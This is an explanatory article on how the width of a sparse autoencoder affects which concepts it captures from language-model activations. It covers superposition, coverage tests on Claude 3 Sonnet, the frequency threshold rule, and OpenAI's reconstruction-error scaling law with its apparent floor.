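# Sparse Autoencoder Size and Missing Concepts: What Small Dictionaries Leave Out and What Larger Ones Fix

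## What a sparse autoencoder does and what it means for a concept to be missing

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to rewrite the internal computations of a larger one, usually a language model, as a short sum of recognisable parts. A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each layer it computes a vector of numbers for every token. This vector, called the activation, holds what the model has computed about the token up to that layer, but its individual coordinates seldom mean much. For example, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An SAE learns a dictionary from a very large sample of activations and describes each activation as a sum of a few dictionary entries. Researchers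 hope that each entry stands for one concept.

Whoever trains an SAE chooses how many entries its dictionary has. The smallest dictionary in *Towards Monosemanticity* had 512. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million entries on GPT-4 activations. Nobody knows in advance how many entries a given model needs, so a small dictionary may well leave concepts out. A concept can be missing in several ways, and whether a larger dictionary helps depends on which of them has occurred.

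### Concepts as directions, and more concepts than dimensions

A concept, for present purposes, is anything the model represents, whether or not a dictionary has an entry for it (research papers usually say "feature"). SAEs depend on an assumption about the form that concepts take, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out in detail: each concept has its own direction in the space of activations, and the model signals the concept by adding some amount of that direction. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the strengths of the concepts present and w₁, w₂ their directions, the activation is

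x = s₁w₁ + s₂w₂ + s₃w₃ + …

The best-known evidence that networks represent concepts as directions comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". This representation is also practical, because a neuron in the next layer can detect a direction in a single step.

A space of n dimensions has room for at most n mutually perpendicular directions, and a large language model presumably has many more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, the model gives concepts directions that are only nearly perpendicular. The number of such directions that fit grows exponentially with n, but they can interfere with each other: reading one concept also picks up a little of every overlapping concept that is present. This interference stays low as long as concepts are sparse, meaning that each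 is absent from most tokens.

Elhage and colleagues showed this happening in very small networks trained on synthetic data. They gave a network five concepts to store in two dimensions. When the concepts were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the concepts in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The researchers called it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. But if real models do something similar, an activation of n numbers can hold more than n concepts, and a list of n parts is too short to separate them.

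### The equations

Given an activation x, an SAE with m latents (dictionary entries) first computes one number per latent and then adds up the latents' directions in those amounts:

f = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

The first line is the encoder, where E is a matrix of learned weights, b is a vector of offsets, and σ is a function that sets most of the results to zero and leaves none negative. The second line is the decoder, where dᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i, c is a constant vector, and x̂ is the reconstruction. The SAE's width, m, is usually much larger than the number of coordinates in x. Bricken and colleagues trained widths from 512 to 131,072 on activations with 512 coordinates. Recovering m values from so few numbers is feasible only because almost all of the values are zero on any one token.

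Training adjusts all of these weights to reduce a loss with two parts,

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·S(f)

where the first part is the squared reconstruction error and S grows as more latents switch on, or as they switch on more strongly. The coefficient λ sets how much sparsity counts against accuracy. The usual yardstick for sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active on a token. For a fixed width and training method, a lower L0 normally means a larger error.

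Four versions of the sparsity term are common. The original SAEs of Bricken and colleagues use an L1 penalty, which makes S the sum of the latents' values. This penalises the size of the values as well as the number of active latents, so it pulls every active value below its proper level. For example, if only one latent is active, with a direction of length one and a true strength of a, the loss is lowest when the latent's value is a − λ/2. TopK SAEs, which Gao and colleagues brought to language models at scale, drop the penalty and keep only the k largest values on each token. BatchTopK SAEs, introduced in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024), keep the largest values across a whole batch of tokens, with an average of k per token, so some tokens get a single latent and others more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the comparison within the batch.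 JumpReLU SAEs, introduced in *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), learn a separate threshold for each latent, pass values above it unchanged, and penalise the number of active latents directly.

### Three latents in a plane

A small example shows what these equations do. Suppose activations have two coordinates and the model stores three concepts, A, B and C, at 120° to one another: A along (1, 0), B along (−0.5, 0.87) and C along (−0.5, −0.87). The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this arrangement. Now take an SAE with three latents whose decoder directions match the concepts exactly. Its encoder computes the activation's component along each direction and sets negative results to zero.

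| Concepts present | Activation | Latent values (A, B, C) | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at strength 2 | (2, 0) | 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 0 |
| A at 2, B at 1 | (1.5, 0.87) | 1.5, 0, 0 | (1.5, 0) | 0.75 |
| A, B and C at 1 each | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |

When only A is present, the SAE reconstructs the activation exactly, because the overlaps with B and C are negative and the encoder sets them to zero. When A and B are both present, it fails even though the dictionary is perfect. Latent values of 2, 1 and 0 would have reconstructed the activation exactly, but A's presence cancels the signal that should have activated latent B. In the last row, the three directions sum to zero, so the activation is the same as for a token with no concepts. The reconstruction error is zero, yet all three concepts are missing. No dictionary could recover them, because they were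 lost inside the model.

### Two questions about capture

An SAE can "capture" a concept in two senses, and either can hold without the other. The first is that the reconstruction x̂ keeps enough information to tell, without access to x, whether the concept was present. The second is that the dictionary has one latent for the concept, which switches on when the concept is present and stays off otherwise.

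If we replace the three latents above with four that point right, left, up and down, the dictionary can rebuild every activation in the plane exactly, with at most two latents active. It loses no information about B, but none of its latents stands for B. It represents B as 0.5 of "left" plus 0.87 of "up", and both of those latents also respond to other things. A dictionary of 360 latents, one for each degree of the compass, has a similar problem. If only one latent can be active at a time, its L0 is 1 and its error never exceeds 1% of the activation's length, but most of its latents stand for arbitrary mixtures of A, B and C. Gao and colleagues note more generally in a footnote that an infinitely wide SAE with a single active latent can reconstruct perfectly while being "completely structure-less and uninteresting".

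The table shows the opposite case. The dictionary has a latent for B that points in exactly the right direction, but its reconstruction of the token with A and B is indistinguishable from its reconstruction of a token with only A at strength 1.5.

Whether an activation contains information about a concept also depends on the readout used to recover it. Shi and colleagues analyze two concepts that point in opposite directions along one dimension, where each concept is present on a random fraction p of tokens. The best linear readout explains half of the variance in either concept, however rare they are. A readout that can set negative values to zero explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance, or about 95% when p is 0.05. So a linear probe (a simple classifier trained to detect a concept from the activation) can score badly on a concept that another readout could recover.

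Low reconstruction error is therefore evidence that an SAE preserves the information in the model's activations, but rather weak evidence that it has a latent for a particular concept. Most proposed uses of SAEs, such as watching a model for one concept or turning that concept up and down, need that latent.

### Four ways for a concept to be missing

- The dictionary may have no latent for the concept at all, in which case most of what the concept adds to the activation ends up in the reconstruction error.
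- The concept may be mixed into another latent, so that one dictionary entry responds to it and to something else.
- The concept may be split among several narrower latents, or absorbed, which means that its general latent stops firing on cases that a more specific latent has taken over.
- The concept may not be expressible as a sparse sum of directions, so that no single latent could stand for it in a dictionary of any width.

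Mixing takes two forms with different causes. In feature hedging, an SAE is too narrow to give two correlated concepts a latent each, so it puts part of one into the latent for the other because this reduces the reconstruction error. In feature composition, two separate concepts that occur together get one combined latent. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough to describe any coloured shape, with two active at a time. A wider SAE has room for nine, one for each combination, so "blue square" needs only one active latent, which the sparsity term favours. The nine-latent dictionary loses no information, but it has no latent for blue, while the smaller dictionary does.

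Absorption is harder to notice because the general latent still looks right wherever it fires. Shi and colleagues describe a case in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, where a latent for words beginning with S did not fire on "short", which had its own latent. Matryoshka SAEs are one attempt to fix this. They train the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation without the rest.

The survey's examples of structure that does not fit the format include the days of the week, which GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, arranges in a circle. A dictionary can cover a circle with latents that each respond to a stretch of it. A wider dictionary divides the circle into finer stretches but never produces a latent for the circle itself. Dense structure is hard to capture for another reason. It is present on nearly every token, so a latent for it would incur the sparsity penalty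 almost all the time, and training may reach a lower loss by leaving it in the error.

Making the autoencoder wider is a natural fix for an absent latent and for hedging. It is a much less obvious fix for composition, splitting or absorption, since these become possible only when the autoencoder has spare latents.

### The 2023 conjecture

Bricken and colleagues knew that SAEs of different widths learn different latents, and they interpreted the differences optimistically. They trained SAEs of increasing width on a one-layer language model. Their main example was base64, a scheme for writing binary data as ordinary letters and digits, which appears in web pages and source code. At width 512, one latent fired on all base64 text. At width 4,096, three latents together seemed to cover the same text, and at width 16,384 there were many more. They called this feature splitting.

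Two of the three latents at the middle width were easy to explain because one responded more to letters and the other to digits. This difference affected the model's predictions. Two digits in a row would normally form a single token, so a lone digit is unlikely to be followed by another, and the digit latent gave digits much less support as the next token. The third latent puzzled the authors until they noticed that it responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. It was responding to base64 strings that encode readable text. The authors had not been looking for that distinction, and the width-512 dictionary did not show it.

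From cases like this they conjectured that an SAE of unlimited width would return "some idealized set of features". On this view, the model's true features form tight clusters of similar directions. A small dictionary covers each cluster with one or two broad latents, and a larger one divides it among more specific latents, so a small dictionary is a usable summary and choosing the "correct" width matters less than it might seem. Leask and colleagues later described the hoped-for features more strictly, as unique, complete, and atomic (none breaks down into smaller ones).

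No experiment can train an SAE of unlimited width, so researchers can only check the trend. If the conjecture is right, wider dictionaries should keep adding concepts that narrower ones lacked and sharpening the latents they already had, and the set of latents should eventually stabilize. Base64 shows how this could fail. Going from 512 latents to 4,096 apparently lost no information, but it replaced the single latent for base64 with three narrower ones. That is progress only if the three are closer to what the model uses than the broad one was.

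Bricken and colleagues noticed that latents could merge as well as split from one width to the next. They suggested that some concepts might be curved surfaces with no finite list of directions, which could explain why splitting kept going, and that on some accounts the number of true features "may not be well-posed". They also found hundreds of latents for the word "the" in particular contexts, such as physics, and wondered whether the L1 penalty had pushed the SAE towards these narrow latents even though the model represented "the" and physics separately. They guessed that the model does use such combinations, at least to some extent, because they allow sharper predictions about the next word.

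## Counting which named concepts large dictionaries contain

One way to check the 2023 conjecture is to list concepts that a model demonstrably has and look for each one in dictionaries of several widths. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) did this for Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. Its figures date from May 2024 and cover one layer of one model, but later attempts to reach rare concepts start from them.

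### Three dictionaries for one layer

Templeton and colleagues took activations from the middle of the network's residual stream, where they expected to find abstract concepts. The residual stream is the running total to which every layer adds its output. They trained three SAEs on these activations with an L1 penalty and the same sparsity coefficient. In all three, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

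Many of the latents in the larger dictionaries were dead, meaning they were never active over a sample of 10 million tokens.

| SAE | Latents | Dead | Live (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

The largest dictionary was 32 times as wide as the smallest but had only about 11 times as many live latents. The authors expected better training methods to reduce the number of dead latents, which are avoidable at small scale. In *Beyond SAEs* (2026), five kinds of SAE trained on Pythia-160M, a small open language model, averaged no more than one dead latent each at about 32 active latents per token. Those dictionaries were only 4 to 16 times as wide as the activations, so they are weak evidence about dictionaries with tens of millions of latents. The same results also show that live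 latents can duplicate others. In the SAE type closest to Anthropic's, about 247 did, and 92% of the dictionary was usable.

The definition of "dead" may also include some working latents. A latent that fires once in 100 million tokens has a 90% chance of not firing in a sample of 10 million. The live counts could therefore leave out latents for the very rare concepts at issue here.

### The coverage test

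To find out whether a dictionary had a latent for a given concept, Templeton and colleagues went through four steps:

1. They gave the model a short prompt ending in the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded which latents were active on the last token.
2. They kept the five latents with the highest values.
3. They had Claude 3 Sonnet write an explanation of what each of the five fires on.
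4. A human rater read the explanations and judged whether any of them specifically indicated the concept, or some subset of it, as the most important part.

In the authors' borderline example, an explanation that read "mentions of mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would fail, but one that read "especially Richard Feynman" would barely pass.

Coverage rose with width, but even the largest dictionary had gaps. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. In the 34M dictionary, the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. London has 32, so roughly 13 had no latent that passed the test.

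Some concepts appeared only in the larger dictionaries. For example, the 4M and 34M SAEs had a group of latents about earthquakes, but the researchers found nothing related among the nearest latents of the 1M SAE. Other new latents subdivided a concept that the smaller dictionary already had. The 1M SAE had one "San Francisco" latent, while the 34M SAE had eleven. So a larger dictionary recovers some concepts that a smaller one misses, but fewer than the number of latents it adds.

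### The frequency rule

Whether a concept gets a latent depends heavily on how often it appears in the training data. Chemical elements that appeared often almost always had a latent, while those that appeared rarely did not have one. Templeton and colleagues measured this for 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose concepts with an unambiguous one-word name and estimated each concept's frequency by searching for that word in text similar to the SAEs' training data.

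The result was surprisingly regular. For each SAE, take the frequency at which a concept becomes more likely than not to have a latent. This threshold was always slightly below one divided by the number of live latents:

threshold frequency ≈ 1 / (number of live latents)

The threshold was about one appearance in a million tokens for the 1M SAE, one in 2.7 million for the 4M SAE, and one in 12 million for the 34M SAE, which has 12 million live latents. It was similar across the four categories. After multiplying each concept's frequency by the number of live latents, the authors found that the curves for the three SAEs roughly coincided and rose in an S-shape from rare concepts to common ones.

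Frequency probably matters because the training loss is an average over tokens, so a latent that helps only when one concept is present lowers the loss in proportion to how often that concept occurs. Other things being equal, an SAE with a limited number of latents therefore does best by using them for common concepts. Templeton and colleagues speculated that the exact form of the rule might come from Zipf's law, under which the nth most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/n. If a dictionary with N live latents covers the N most common concepts, the rarest of them has a frequency of c/N for some constant c. Zipf's law alone does not explain why c should be close to one.

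The rule may not hold for all concepts or dictionary sizes. Its evidence comes from concrete nouns with distinctive names. Searching for a word can't measure how often text involves deception or sarcasm, because text can involve either without naming it. The rule is also based on three SAEs, whose live feature counts span a factor of about 11.

### The price of rare concepts

Templeton and colleagues nevertheless used it to predict that finding a latent dedicated to a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would require around a billion live latents. That is about 83 times as many live latents as their largest SAE has. If 65% of latents were still dead, the dictionary would need nearly 3 billion latents in total.

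The training data would also have to grow 83-fold if an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of a concept to learn it, because the amount of text needed would then be proportional to the number of latents. Compute scales with the number of latents times the number of training steps, so it would rise by 83 × 83, or about 7,000-fold, for a single layer. In the authors' scaling runs, loss fell as a power law with compute, and the best number of training steps grew slightly more slowly than the best number of latents, but those runs minimised loss and did not measure coverage of rare concepts. The authors thought that getting every concept in every layer would take much more compute than training the underlying model had, and they called this untenable. They suggested architectures that need less compute, such as a mixture of experts, in which only part of the dictionary runs on each token, and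 methods that learn rare concepts from less data.

The SAEs' training data closely resembled Sonnet's, so a concept that was rare in one was rare in the other. The frequency result therefore doesn't show whether latents were missing because of the SAEs' training data or because of how Sonnet itself had learned the concepts. The answer matters for any method that uses less compute, and one way to test it is to keep the model fixed and change the text used to train the SAE.

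Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, ran an experiment close to that one. They started with an existing SAE of 16,384 latents for Gemma-2b, a small Google model. They used 9,200 tokens from physics papers to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of similar text from a general web corpus, then trained one copy of the SAE further on the retrieved text and another on the whole corpus. They counted a token in a physics test set as covered if it was among the ten next tokens that some latent's decoder direction most promotes. At about 100 active latents per token, the specialised SAE covered a considerably higher proportion of rare tokens, many of them physics terms. Both SAEs had the same width and were trained on the same model, so at least part of the frequency effect comes from the SAE's own training data.

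This check is looser than Anthropic's, since a token can be in a latent's top ten without the latent representing that token's concept. Specialised SAEs also helped in a procedure that removes gender cues from a classifier of people's occupations, raising worst-group accuracy by 12.5%. A further variant, trained with a loss that gives more weight to badly reconstructed examples, covered rare concepts more broadly but gave less fine-grained control over each.

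In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs from scratch on 195,000 medical question-and-answer examples, or about 50 million tokens, using two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. Their SAEs explained roughly 15–20% more variance than Gemma Scope, Google's general-purpose SAEs, at every sparsity level they compared. Individual latents matched clinical concepts such as infectious mononucleosis. They concluded from the small remaining error that a domain-specific SAE of reasonable size can learn all the features a domain requires. This conclusion seems too strong, because a dictionary can reconstruct medical activations well without having a latent for every medical concept, and exam questions probably cover a narrower range of language than medicine does.

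The frequency rule suggests that a dictionary trained on a narrow domain might need far fewer latents to capture a rare concept. Suppose a concept appears once in a billion tokens of general text, and always within a field that makes up a thousandth of that text. In text from that field alone, it appears once in a million tokens, so about a million live latents should be enough. This approach requires knowing in advance which field contains the concept.

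### Does a missing latent mean a missing concept?

The coverage test can undercount or overcount the concepts in a dictionary. It examines only the five strongest latents on one token of one prompt, so it would miss a borough's latent that ranked sixth or fired on a later word. It also depends on the wording of Sonnet's explanations. If Sonnet described a Camden latent as "areas of London", the rater would have to mark Camden as missing. The test can overcount because a latent for part of a concept counts as a success.

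The paper itself raises a more basic objection. An SAE without a latent for New York City might have one for "large non-capital city" and another for "in New York state", which together would identify the city. Some 45,000 latents form about a billion pairs, so if every pair picked out something meaningful, a small dictionary could distinguish a billion concepts. Most pairs would mean nothing, but the billion-latent estimate still applies only to concepts that each need their own latent.

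A user who relies on a combination of SAE latents to recognise a concept may lose accuracy that the original activations would have allowed. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) compared the two approaches on the classes in Imagenette, a small collection of labelled photographs. A linear classifier trained on the original representation reached an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses, with a maximum of 1) of about 0.998. The best combinations of latents reached 0.897 for a TopK SAE and 0.752 for one with a standard ReLU encoder. The comparison somewhat favours the classifier, which had more help from the labels.

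Even a concept that passes the test may not have a latent that tracks it closely. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus grade about 1,000 activations of each of four latents by how well the text matched the latent's description. For the latent they labelled "Golden Gate Bridge", nearly all of the strongest activations were on references to the bridge, but some weaker ones were on other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. The researchers considered several explanations, including that the model uses weak activations to represent uncertainty, that the SAE separates concepts imperfectly, and that overlapping directions interfere with each other. They were less concerned about weak activations because strong ones have the most effect on the model's behaviour. Weak activations matter more to someone who wants to detect every mention of a concept, because any threshold high enough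 to exclude unrelated text may also exclude real mentions.

The researchers found it harder to measure the opposite failure, in which a latent does not fire although its concept is present. As a basic check, they fed the model the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, and the bridge latent had the highest average activation each time. They had no comparable check for the boroughs or the elements. A latent that fires on "The physicist Richard Feynman" may therefore not fire on other mentions of him, and absorption is one possible reason.

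More recent studies include an untrained dictionary as a control, which the 2024 count lacked. With enough random directions, some will match a labelled concept by chance. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) measured how well individual latents matched labelled concepts in photographs, and found that an untrained SAE's scores rose steadily with dictionary size. After subtracting this baseline, the paper found that larger dictionaries were not consistently better. For the image model DINOv2, BatchTopK SAEs did best at 512 latents and declined beyond that, while TopK SAEs generally improved up to 2,048.

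A lenient criterion can produce many matches by chance. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) counted coverage for AlphaEarth, a Google DeepMind model that summarises satellite observations of the Earth's surface. The paper counted a class as covered if any latent could separate it from the rest with an AUROC of at least 0.60. AUROC is the probability that a random member of the class scores higher than a random non-member, so 0.50 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper also repeated the count at 0.65 for some dictionaries.

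| Representation | Classes covered at 0.60 (of 159) | Classes covered at 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Original embedding | 151 | – |
| Trained BatchTopK SAE | 140 | 116 |
| Untrained random dictionary | 120 | 88 |

All the trained SAEs covered fewer classes than the original embedding did, and the worst, with 111, covered fewer than the random dictionary. Anthropic used a much stricter criterion for Claude 3 Sonnet, so these worrying results may not carry over. A random direction is unlikely to get an explanation specific to one London borough. There is also no obvious reason why chance matches would make the threshold frequency vary with the number of live latents. Chance probably explains little of the 60%, but confirming this would require running the same test on an untrained dictionary.

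### How many concepts could there be?

Measuring how much of a chosen list of concepts a dictionary covers doesn't show how many concepts there are in total. Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of the total for Sonnet and wondered whether a total was "even the right frame". They thought it quite likely that they were "orders of magnitude short".

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, studied mathematically how many concepts would fit in a layer. They considered a layer with d dimensions that stores m concepts as directions, with at most k present at a time and strengths between −1 and 1. They required a linear readout to recover every concept's strength to within an error ε, whichever concepts are present.

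Their construction uses random directions. If no two directions overlap by more than ε/k, then k concepts can together disturb the reading of another by at most k × ε/k = ε. Random directions are likely to overlap that little once d is somewhat larger than 4k² ln(m)/ε². Solving for m shows that the layer can hold roughly

m = exp(ε²d / 4k²)

concepts, a number that grows exponentially with the dimension.

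The formula is extremely sensitive to k, the number of concepts present at a time. For a layer with 10,000 dimensions (Anthropic has not disclosed Sonnet's size) and an allowed error of 0.5, the construction accommodates about 70 billion concepts if five are present at a time, but only about 500 if ten are. That is fewer than the 10,000 concepts that perpendicular directions would accommodate. If the true k is anywhere near 300, Anthropic's upper limit on the average number of latents active at a time in its SAEs, the construction guarantees nothing useful for a layer of this size.

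Real models may do better, because the guarantee covers the worst case, in which all the interference adds up in the same direction. A model that tolerates occasional errors could store more. But a better choice of directions would not improve the worst case by much, because Garg and colleagues proved that any arrangement with a linear readout needs a dimension of at least a constant times (k²/log k) × log(m/k). A readout that searches for the sparsest explanation of the whole activation needs only about k × log(m/k).

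An SAE's encoder is closer to the linear case. It computes a weighted sum for each latent, adds an offset and applies a simple nonlinearity. Garg and colleagues showed that the offset and nonlinearity do not significantly raise the number of concepts a layer can store for such a readout. In principle, a model could therefore pack concepts too densely for an SAE of any width to read reliably. It is unclear whether a model would gain from this, since its own later layers would also have difficulty reading the concepts. A working model may use far fewer concepts than it could store. Shi and colleagues review results showing that, for some families of logical tasks, a network needs more width to compute a set of outputs than to store them.

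All of this assumes one direction per concept. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) extends the argument to concepts that each occupy several dimensions, such as the days of the week, which are arranged in a circle. A model could still hold exponentially many of these concepts, but the paper's upper and lower bounds on that number are exponentially far apart.

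## Reconstruction error as dictionaries grow

Reconstruction error measures everything that an SAE leaves out of an activation, including anything nobody has named, whereas a count of named concepts depends on who draws up the list. If wide enough dictionaries capture everything, the error should keep falling towards zero as width grows. In OpenAI's scaling study, the curve that best fitted the error levelled off well above zero, and much of the later research is about what the remaining error consists of.

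### OpenAI's scaling law

Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on GPT-4 activations from a layer five-sixths of the way through the network. They divided each SAE's squared error by the error of always guessing the average activation, so a score of 0.30 means that 30% of the variance is unexplained. A much smaller share of their latents died than in Anthropic's largest dictionaries, because they initialized each latent's encoder weights parallel to its decoder direction and added a loss term that trained dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones missed. Up to 90% of latents died in their tests without such measures, but only 7% of the 16 million latents in their largest SAE died with them, so most of the extra width was usable.

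For SAEs trained until the error stopped improving, they fitted one formula to the error as a function of the number of latents, n, and the number active on each token, k:

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k · ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second does not contain n at all, so it is a floor that no increase in width can lower. With 32 active latents the formula reduces to

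error = 1.49 × n^(−0.163) + 0.199

The published coefficients give these values:

| Latents | Error with 32 active | Error with 128 active |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 (2^17) | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 1,048,576 (2^20) | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 16,777,216 (2^24) | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| No limit (the floor) | 0.20 | 0.18 |

With 32 active latents, going from one million latents to 16 million cuts the error from 0.36 to 0.30. The part above the floor falls from about 0.16 to 0.10. Halving that part, for a total error of 0.25, would take about 71 times as many latents, or about a billion. Training compute grows faster than width because wider SAEs also need more tokens to converge. For GPT-4, the number of tokens grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents, so an SAE 16 times wider needs about six times as many tokens and nearly 100 times as much compute.

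The value for 16 million latents is a prediction. OpenAI trained an SAE of that size but lacked the compute to train it to convergence and left it out of the consistent series. The law also holds only while k is small compared with the number of coordinates in the activation, since reconstruction becomes trivial when the two are close. Within the GPT-4 family, a larger language model needed a larger SAE to reach the same error, and the error fell more slowly as the SAE widened.

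Gao and colleagues point out that a lower error at greater width is not entirely a gain. Identifying one latent among 2^24 takes 24 bits, compared with 20 bits for one among 2^20, so the identities of 32 active latents can carry 128 more bits about the activation. Some of the improvement would therefore appear even if the additional latents didn't correspond to anything in particular.

### Is the floor real?

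OpenAI's researchers expected no floor, because an arbitrarily large SAE can reconstruct any activation perfectly, but including a constant made their fits substantially better. They tentatively suggest that activations contain components with varying amounts of structure, and that the less structured ones are harder to learn. To test the extreme case, they trained SAEs on Gaussian noise with 768 coordinates. The error fell as n^(−0.04), compared with about n^(−0.26) for GPT-2 small, whose activations also have 768 coordinates. At those rates, a 16-fold increase in width removes about half the error on GPT-2 small but only 10% on noise.

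A component that shrinks this slowly would be hard to distinguish from a constant over the widths trained so far. The floor may therefore be a very slow decline that the formula represents as a constant. Shi and colleagues write in their survey that the constant belongs to a fitted curve whose origin remains unresolved, and that even curved concepts do not by themselves imply that some error must remain at unlimited width.

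*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a power law without a floor for TopK SAEs trained on embeddings of about 425,000 scientific abstracts. An embedding is a single vector that summarises a whole text. The error fell as a power of width, with exponents between 0.12 and 0.18, and the fits explained more than 93% of the variation. However, the widths ran only from two to nine times the size of the embedding, a 4.5-fold range. Over the same range of widths, OpenAI's formula for 32 active latents differs from a pure power law by only about 0.2%, even though it has a floor of 0.20. The embedding results are therefore compatible with either a floor or no floor.

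The broadest re-test has the opposite problem, with many layers but few dictionary widths at most of them. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) fitted the law separately at all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 844 SAEs from Gemma Scope. The rate at which error fell with width varied from layer to layer, so OpenAI's exponent from a single layer of GPT-4 is not a general constant. Measures of the activations' shape, such as their curvature and local number of dimensions, predicted this variation better than layer depth did. But most layers had only two widths in common, and two points cannot distinguish an error floor from a slow decline. The paper could estimate floors only at the six layers with at least three widths. As predicted, those floors were higher where the activations had more dimensions and more curvature. This gives some support for a real floor,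 but six estimates from so few widths can't establish that one exists.

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) offers a simpler explanation for the falling part of the curve. It considers an SAE that gives one latent to each concept, starting with the most common. If the i-th most common concept has a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)), and each missing concept adds the same amount of error whenever it occurs, then the error with N latents is proportional to the total frequency of all concepts after the N-th, which is proportional to N^(−α). OpenAI's exponent of 0.163 would then mean that frequencies fall as i^(−1.163), fairly close to Zipf's law, which Anthropic's researchers suggested as the reason for their frequency rule.

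The match is suggestive, but the model is incomplete. OpenAI's exponent rises from 0.163 with 32 active latents to about 0.22 with 128, even though the frequencies of concepts in text do not depend on how an SAE is set up. Michaud and colleagues also show that a power law can arise when an SAE uses its new latents to cover a common curved concept more and more finely. A smooth fall in error therefore does not by itself show that a wider dictionary is finding new concepts.

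### Effects on the model and on the latents

Because reconstruction error can fall for uninteresting reasons, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI also replaced the language model's real activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much its predictions worsened. With k fixed, this damage shrank along a clean power law as the squared error fell. It was still large for the 16-million-latent SAE. With that SAE's reconstruction substituted, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute would have. The same SAE scores 98.2% on a more common scale, which compares the damage with that of setting the activation to zero. That scale is generous because zeroing the activation harms predictions so much that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison.

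They then tested individual latents, mostly on GPT-2 small. For 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as identifying a text's sentiment, they looked for the single latent that best predicted the answer. They also tried to explain latents with simple text patterns, and they switched latents off one at a time to see how many of the model's next-token predictions changed. Wider SAEs generally did better on all these measures. Switching off one latent had an effect equivalent to changing about 10–14% of the predictions, compared with 60% for switching off one coordinate of the activation.

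These results are the best evidence in the study that widening improves the dictionary as well as the reconstruction. The classification test favours larger dictionaries because they have more chances of a lucky match, and Gao and colleagues' comparison with the activation's own coordinates doesn't correct for this. But scores on GPT-4 also improved as each SAE trained with a fixed number of latents, so chance matches cannot explain all of the success.

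Increasing k, the number of active latents, made latents harder to explain with text patterns but narrowed their effects on the model's predictions. At k = 512, close to GPT-2 small's 768 coordinates, many latents fired on a large share of tokens and these trends no longer held.

### Predicting the error from the activation

If the leftover error consists mainly of concepts that have no latent yet, it should have a recognisable structure. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) looked for this structure in the error of published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. ("Dark matter" is their name for the leftover error, although Shi and colleagues warn that the literature uses the term for several quantities.) They collected about 247,000 activations, fitted predictors of the error to 150,000 and tested them on the rest.

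Their first test uses a linear probe, in this case a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, to predict the size of the error from the original activation. To see why this might work, suppose the activation is a sum of concepts in perpendicular directions, where concept P always has strength 2 and concept Q always has strength 3. The squared length of the activation is 4 when only P is present, 9 when only Q is present, and 13 when both are. A probe that gives P's direction a weight of 2 and Q's direction a weight of 3 produces exactly these numbers. If the error is also a sum of concepts that are nearly perpendicular and rarely present together, a probe should predict its squared length too.

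The probes explained 70% to 95% of the variance (R²) in the size of the error, and did worse in the first few and last few layers. Simpler predictors, including token identity, activation length and the number of active latents, did much worse than the full activation except in the earliest layers. The probes' success is consistent with the error containing many missing concepts, but doesn't establish it. A probe could also succeed by detecting that a text is computer code, for example, if SAEs reconstruct code badly for some other reason.

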